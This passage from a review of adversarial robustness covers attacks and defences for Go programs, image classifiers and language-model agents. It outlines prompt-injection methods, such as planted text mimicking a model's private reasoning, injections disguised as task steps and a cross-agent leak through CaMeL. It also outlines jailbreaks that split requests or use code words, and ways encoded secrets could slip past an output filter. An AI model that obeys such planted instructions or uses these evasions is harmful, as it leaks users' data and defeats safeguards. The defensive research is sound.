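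| Nine rounds of training | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker trained only on the finished program | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of neural network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where a rule against repeating the board stops it from recapturing. The developer added positions from this attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the researchers beat the May version with a larger ring.

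For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated the cycle. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained on. But the ninth attacker, which it hadn't trained on, won 42% of its games even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move.

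The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat. The ninth attacker beat those versions too, and Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck. Someone who stopped after one of those three rounds might have wrongly concluded that KataGo was now secure.

The ninth attacker had practised on every intermediate version of KataGo, which an outsider couldn't do. So the researchers trained another attacker, starting from an early version of the original one, that practised only on the finished program. After 500 days of processor time, it won over 60% of games when KataGo searched 256 steps. It reached that level faster than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. But after 1,401 days, it won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps, where the original attacker had won almost every game. The nine rounds therefore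 made new attacks harder to find only when KataGo searched deeply.

Producing the attacks for the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. The researchers suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, and nine rounds are too few to rule that out.

The last defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. A retrained ring attack still won 78% of games, although the change should have helped if the original type was bad at recognising large rings. Even the original attacker, which had never played the new program, won 2.5% of games at 512 steps.

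Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, differing in its size, its position and the stones inside it. Human players find all of these variations about equally easy to answer. The defended programs had learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

### Training a language model against a live search

*SecPO* uses fresh attacks to train a language model against prompt injection:

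1. The training program takes a request and a document, and plants an unrelated instruction in the document.
2. An attacking model writes eight versions of the planted text. The model in training responds to each, and a judge scores how closely it followed the planted instruction.
3. The attacking model revises the best version and tries again, for 30 rounds and 240 tries in all.
4. The program trains the model to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to the planted instruction.

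The researchers also changed the training objective. The usual method, which Meta SecAlign used, discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour, so that it stays useful. But the original model obeys planted instructions, so this also holds back the defence. The new objective keeps the model close to a different target:

target(answer | document with injection) = original model(answer | document without injection)

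Training used the PAIR search. The tests used three other attacks: TAP, the evolutionary search from Nasr and colleagues' study, and PISmith, which trains a new attacking model against each defended model. Each succeeded at least 98% of the time on the undefended models.

| Model and training | Evolutionary search, 800 tries | TAP, 800 tries | PISmith, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple stored attacks | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
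| Llama 3.1 8B, fresh attacks | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fresh attacks and new objective | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, simple stored attacks | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, attacks saved from the Llama run | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, saved attacks and new objective | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

Fresh attacks made a large difference to Llama. But Qwen, a larger model, did almost as well or better with attacks saved from Llama's training, once it had the new objective. The strength of the attacks may therefore matter more than whether they target the model in training. Nobody trained the same model both ways, so the results don't show how much freshness itself adds.

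In another experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of attack strength by training Qwen with a different method in two separate runs, one on simple attacks and one on the saved attacks, with the rest of the training data unchanged. The evolutionary search succeeded 86.7% of the time against the model trained on simple attacks and 34.4% of the time against the one trained on saved attacks.

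TAP and the evolutionary search both use a language model to reword attacks, as PAIR does, so they aren't completely new to the defence. Instructions hidden in images differ more from PAIR's attacks. An image attack with 1,600 tries never achieved any of three goals against the trained Qwen, although it had succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against the original model. That is encouraging for a defence trained only on text, but the attack may have failed because its search stalled.

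In AgentDojo, the evolutionary search succeeded against the trained Qwen in 7 of 80 scenarios, compared with 65 against the undefended model. The trained model completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks, about the same as before training. According to *SecPO*, training raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 109 to 227 and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90.

Those averages leave out the failed searches, which an attacker also has to run. If every failed search used all 800 tries, the attacker needed about 8,600 queries per success against the trained model, compared with roughly 300 before training, a much larger increase than the twofold rise in the average. Even so, someone who wants one company's files might be willing to make 8,600 queries.

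As in Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacks that still worked were often disguised as a step in the user's task. In one, a project's instruction file included a requirement to write and run an extra program before the project's tests could pass. The agent did so, and also fixed the user's original problem.

### An attacker that trains alongside the defender

OpenAI has tried a larger version of this approach, in which the attacker also learns. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model trained by self-play, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the later stages of training its main models.

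In each round, the program gives the attacker, GPT-Red, a goal and one place to plant text, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red can test drafts on a defending model and see the results before submitting a final version. GPT-Red receives a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender receives one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. Training then updates both models.

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker was the most robust on tests held out of training. They also found that an attacker with a single opponent tended to settle on one narrow kind of attack, so they trained GPT-Red against many opponents.

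An early version of GPT-Red found a way to plant text that looks like the target's private reasoning, which the target then treats as its own. About 95% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 and about 4% against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Another research group independently discovered the same technique around the same time, so OpenAI couldn't have counted on finding it first.

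Wallace and colleagues kept several kinds of attack out of GPT-5.6's training:

| Held back from training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| The more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks; one set of tasks from each area, such as web search; all tasks for coding agents | Resisted over 50% of attacks, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
| The scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, with GPT-Red writing new attacks | Less than 4% of attempts succeeded |
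| Attacks that people wrote for the same competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

The first row is the hardest test because it includes attacks chosen for their strength, although some apparent failures come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors. The result is much worse than the one in OpenAI's announcement. *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Those attacks are typed into a chat, while the table covers attacks planted in material the model reads.

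The human attacks are also an easy test, since people wrote them for older models. GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker, beating GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the 4% measures how GPT-5.6 does against a familiar attacker in new scenarios.

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to produce attacks for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could revise its drafts against the new model, but its weights never adapted to GPT-5.6. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go. Kurakin and colleagues found that a stronger attacker could beat Gemini models that had resisted weaker ones, and the same may be true of GPT-5.6.

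OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. Each generation has resisted GPT-Red's attacks better than the last. OpenAI hopes that more robust models will in turn help it train better attackers. However, OpenAI ran all the tests itself, and outsiders can't repeat them because it keeps GPT-Red private.

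### Making a universal jailbreak expensive

A defence that doesn't stop every new attack can still be useful if it makes attacks difficult enough. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to do this for universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. A person with little training would need answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only a few is less dangerous.

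In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe two filters, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. They wrote rules about which topics to allow and which to block, and had language models generate examples of both. They then disguised the examples with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques, and trained the filters on the results.

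Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to attack an early version of its filters, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours. Nobody submitted a method that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the filters also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have released them.

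A later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreaks whose disguises the researchers had left out of its training, while the model alone blocked 14%. The set was fixed, however, so nobody could adapt the attacks to the new filters. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. Four people got it to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

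*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that Anthropic found in further testing. One spreads a harmful request across pieces of harmless text and has the model reassemble it. The other gets the model to answer in code words that look innocent without the question. Both exploit the fact that one filter checked only the prompt and the other only the answer. In response, Anthropic built a filter that checks the answer together with the prompt.

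The next table covers the old system and three newer ones. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
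| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The tests found too few weaknesses to rank the newer systems. Even if the production version were no better than the old one, a test of 198,000 attempts would find at most one weakness about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, which is stronger evidence of an improvement. The comparison is still rough, because Anthropic changed the questions and the prizes between some of the tests.

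Attackers found four universal jailbreaks for the old system and reported that each took 27 hours on average. The only universal jailbreak found for the combined filter took 100 hours. Attackers found none for the production version in about 1,700 hours, and that version refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's results therefore reflected only what its participants could do.

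Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly when asked normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that used such disguises. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### What decides the race

Whether repeated repairs protect anyone depends on how quickly the defender makes them, how much a new attack costs, and how much harm an attack does before the repair. Suppose an attacker needs F days to find a new attack, and the defender needs R days to notice and fix it. If the attacker then starts again, a working attack exists for

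R / (F + R)

of the time. With invented figures of 30 days for each, that is half the time. Doubling the attacker's search to 60 days reduces it to a third, while cutting the repair to three days reduces it to 9%.

Repairs can be slow even when the developer controls the servers. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw about four months after researchers found it. A secret attack could last longer, since the defender can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about.

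*Rapid Response*, which Peng, Michael and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to speed up repairs. Someone first had to spot at least one example of a new jailbreak. The method then used a language model to write many similar ones and trained a filter on them. With one example of each technique, it cut the success rate of those techniques more than 240-fold and of less similar attacks more than 15-fold.

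Developers now also search for attacks themselves, before anyone uses them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that OpenAI can fix them.

The acceptable delay depends on the harm. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. A vending machine's owner can refund the customer and fix the agent the following week. But a company can't recover a leaked confidential file, and weapon instructions could do harm long after the developer has blocked the jailbreak that produced them.

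Some defenders can't make repairs at all. People use Fawkes and LowKey to make small changes to their photos before posting them online. If a company collects the photos to train a face-recognition system, the changes are supposed to stop the system from recognising the same people in other pictures. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested both tools in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, published in 2022, when Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads.

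Some tools alter people's photos before they are posted online, so that facial recognition models trained on them fail to recognise those people. "Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" found that a company could defeat this protection by keeping the photos until better recognition models became available. The company could do so sooner by running the tool on its own photos and training a model to ignore the changes. The tool's makers can release a stronger version, but that won't protect photos the company already has.

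## Defences that do not depend on predicting the attack

Photos that a company has already collected need protection against recognition models nobody has built yet. Testing can't show that a defence will work against future models, but a proof can if it covers every attack in a clearly stated class. One approach is to prove that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's answer. Another is to limit what a model can do if an attacker fools it.

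### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take the first approach with image classifiers. Their method turns any classifier into one that answers by vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run 100 copies through the original classifier and take the most common answer as the candidate.
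3. Run another 100,000 copies and count how many give that answer. From the count, calculate a cautious estimate, p, that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true share.
4. If p is above one half, return the answer with a certified radius. Otherwise, give no certificate.

No change smaller than the radius can alter the winning answer. The general formula is

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

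Here p_A is a lower bound on the leading answer's share of the vote, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The procedure above sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which gives R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies of a photo "cat". Then p is about 0.989, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.29 and the radius is about 1.15. If the classifier labelled only 90,000 copies "cat", the radius would be 0.63.

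The proof works because changing the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap. Even in the worst case, the share of copies that still come out as "cat" is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. In the example, a change of size 1.0 leaves "cat" with at least 61% of the vote. A change of size 1.2 could leave it with 46%, so the answer might change. The calculation doesn't depend on how the attacker found the change, so it covers search methods that nobody has invented. It also assumes nothing about the original classifier.

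The noise makes the classifier less accurate, though. These are the results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Radius | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, alters each value by less than one level. Rotating the photo or putting a sticker on the object would usually change the image far more than that, so the certificate wouldn't apply.

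A certified answer can also be wrong, since the proof shows only that the answer is stable. A working system that saves time by voting with fewer copies can decline to answer when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit this by making a change inside the radius that pushes the vote towards a tie.

### Certificates for text

Randomised smoothing can't be applied directly to language models, because there is no obvious way to add a small amount of Gaussian noise to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out parts of the text instead. An earlier method, SmoothLLM, alters random characters in N copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses.

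*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out SmoothLLM's certificate. If α is the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the chance that at least half the copies fail is

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With ten copies and an invented α of 80%, the defence holds 99.4% of the time. If α is 40%, it holds only 37% of the time.

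The arithmetic is sound, but α depends on the attack. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack string stops working once k of its characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this assumption rarely holds in practice, because the success rates of GCG and PAIR fall gradually as more characters change. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k or more changes, and calculates the certificate using data from those attacks.

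This is more realistic, but it again depends on known attacks. A held-back attack that tolerates more altered characters will have a lower α, and an attacker who knows about the defence can look for one. Work on better certificates continues. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) claims a guarantee and reports success against both established and adaptive jailbreaks.

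Jailbreaks are also a poor fit for this kind of proof. An image certificate starts from an unaltered image and covers all images close to it. Someone writing a jailbreak can compose the entire prompt, so there may be no unaltered original close to it. A limit on the number of changed characters makes more sense when the attacker can only add a short string to a fixed request.

### Planning before reading

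In a prompt injection, the attacker controls only some of what the system reads, and a developer can build the system around that fact. Debenedetti and colleagues did so with CaMeL, which they introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it separates planning from reading. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague:

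1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, gets a summary and sends it to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps the notes in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, in quarantine, reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't obey a planted instruction to email someone else.
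4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks this information and allows or blocks the call.

Planted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new action. Nasr and colleagues therefore left designs like this out of their tests. The text can still corrupt the summary, or supply a false address if the program looks up the recipient in the notes. The policy check is meant to catch harmful uses of such data.

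Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to groups of agents that call one another and tested five underlying models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's security policies, so its separation of planning from reading was enough to stop nearly all of these attacks.

It is less clear how much CaMeL reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, say that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks, but they cite an unrelated paper for this figure and give no completion rate for an undefended agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on the policy checks halves the share of tasks CaMeL completes in AgentDojo's banking environment. A company that quotes CaMeL's completion rate should therefore say whether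 the checks were on.

### Labels on every piece of data

CaMeL's tracking is a form of information-flow control, an older technique from computer security. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data two labels, one showing whether the data is trusted and the other showing who may read it.

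When the system combines two pieces of data, the result's label carries the restrictions of both. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

A policy then uses the labels. It might allow a payment only if the agent based the decision on trusted data, and a message only if every recipient has permission to read its contents.

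With these rules alone, an agent would soon get stuck, because reading one outside email makes all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, much as CaMeL does, but its planner can choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. If the user wants the agent to schedule any meeting requested in an email, a quarantined model can read the email and answer yes or no to whether it contains a request. That answer is too short to carry a planted instruction, so the policy can let the planner act on it.

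Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the feature that restricts answers to yes or no. The table shows their corrected count of successful attacks and the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policy checks only | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
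| FIDES, policy checks off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, policy checks on | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In the reported tests, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 42% for a basic agent under the same policy checks. The undefended agent averaged 84%, so the protection reduced task completion by about 34 percentage points. The reduction may be smaller with better models. With OpenAI's o1 and the policy checks off, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent.

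The test used a fixed attack, but this matters less here than it would for a trained classifier, because rewording the planted text doesn't change its label. How the labels were chosen matters more. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the known attacks determined which fields the defence treated as untrusted. A company would have to choose its labels without a list of the attacks, and an attacker could look for a field the company had wrongly marked as trusted.

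In one of the ordinary banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent couldn't see the untrusted description of each payment, but it decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the amounts were labelled as trusted. Someone who could choose the size of a payment might therefore be able to trigger a password change.

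The zero in the last row also depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo recorded three successes against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues ruled out after inspecting them by hand. The kinds of case they excluded include attacks that the policy had blocked and actions that it permitted, such as sending a Slack message without a link. The result therefore shows that no attack broke the policy, but an attacker may still have achieved their goal through an action the policy permitted.

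### A filter that leaked nothing

A fixed rule can be much simpler than either of these systems. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's system prompt. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to attack nine configurations of the chatbot, one of them undefended. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the most successful and revised them for the next.

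The table shows how long each defence lasted before a reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for leak severity. A reply containing all three secrets would score 0.9.

| Defence | Rounds before a severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's message | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's message | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
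| Output filter | None in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But they ran the filter three times alone and three times alongside all the other defences, with 5,000 attacks per run, which would make 30,000.

But the scoring program checked for almost the same text as the filter. It searched each reply for an exact copy of a secret (ignoring capitalisation), the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter was designed to block replies containing such text, so the reported leak rate was almost certain to be zero. Rando and colleagues had warned about this circularity in defences that run the judge internally.

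A reply that spelled out the token with spaces between the letters, encoded it in base64, or paraphrased the instructions could have passed the filter and still scored zero. A reply containing half the token would also have scored zero, although the filter might have blocked it, depending on the shortest piece of text the filter matched. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded and reworded leaks can escape both programs.

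The scoring also steered the attacker away from this weakness. The attacker kept the messages that scored best, and messages that drew out an encoded secret scored zero, so the search did not favour that method. A fairer test would give the attacker credit whenever it could recover the secret from a reply, for example by using it to log in. Until someone runs that test, the study supports only the conclusion that the filter stops exact copies.

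When Deep and colleagues combined all the defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything. The worst leak scored 0.10, and one complete secret would have scored 0.30, so no reply contained a complete secret, though the scoring would again have missed encoded ones. This result is more favourable to these defences than the study's conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

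Following their advice to keep secrets out of prompts offers better protection than the filter. If a separate program holds the token and the model only sends requests to that program, no message can make the model reveal the token, because the model never had it.

### Where an unforeseen attack can still get in

CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, so it does not protect against a jailbreak by the user or a malicious instruction that the user unknowingly pastes into the request. A planted instruction can also remain in a summary and lead the reader to do something harmful.

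Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when agents work together. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. A second agent fetched the records from a database where an attacker had planted an instruction, and a third sent messages. All three agents used CaMeL.

The first two agents handled the records as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in that request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction. That model wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outside address. The data leaked even though each agent had followed its own rules.

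Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that the separation will fail in any such hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, if the agents can use all their tools and pass on the results. The 0.2% success rate in their benchmark barely reflected this weakness, because few of the benchmark's attacks exploited it. A policy against emailing applicants' details to outsiders might have stopped the attack, but the policies were off.

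The code that enforces a guarantee can have flaws too. Garby and colleagues found a way to leak secrets past CaMeL's tracking. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a public variable called "rich" to true, and changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, that line doesn't run, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The program can then send an email if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high. An outsider would still have to get the planning model to write such a program, which is difficult when the model can't see planted text.

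A second leak is in the ordinary code that restarts CaMeL after a failed attempt. CaMeL's tracking system does not cover this code. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it. An attacker who can keep triggering attempts could work out the whole secret.

Data can also leak without being sent directly. Tallam and Miller describe a program that requests a web page as many times as the value of a secret number. The requests contain nothing confidential, but the website's owner can learn the number by counting them. Costa and colleagues exclude leaks through timing and the order of tool calls from their guarantee. They argue that blocking every such signal would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent has read something private.

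Policies can fail even when the code works correctly. In the EchoLeak attack, Microsoft's list of approved domains worked as written and still let the data out. Each tool in CaMeL needs its own policy, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent rules. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises the policies for being "temporally local", meaning that they are applied to each call without enough regard to the sequence of calls. The ransomware attack that Kurakin and colleagues describe consists of routine steps, so it could pass checks that cover only one step at a time.

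### Parts small enough to inspect

Defenders can reply that these parts are much easier to check than a language model. An engineer can read a policy to see which payments it allows, but can't tell from a model's weights which emails will fool it. A flaw in the code also has a definite fix. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap between agents by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, which lowered the attack success rate in their benchmark from 0.2% to 0.0%. This fix closes that route however the attacker words the planted text, whereas a model retrained on successful attacks may still fail against new wording. Agents complete fewer tasks with the fix, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

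Garby and colleagues wrote an interpreter for their own language and used the proof checker Lean to verify its security. They proved that secret inputs can't influence public outputs except through steps that a program explicitly marks as exceptions. The proof covers every program written in the language, including those a model generates while the agent is running. It doesn't rule out a program revealing something by failing to finish.

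They also built an agent on this interpreter and tested it in AgentDojo's banking environment. With its protections always on, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

The reply is convincing for the interpreter, which its designers can write once and prove correct for every user. It is weaker for the labels and policies, which each company has to write for itself and update whenever it adds a tool. A computer's proof that the system enforces a policy also does not show that the policy forbids the right things.
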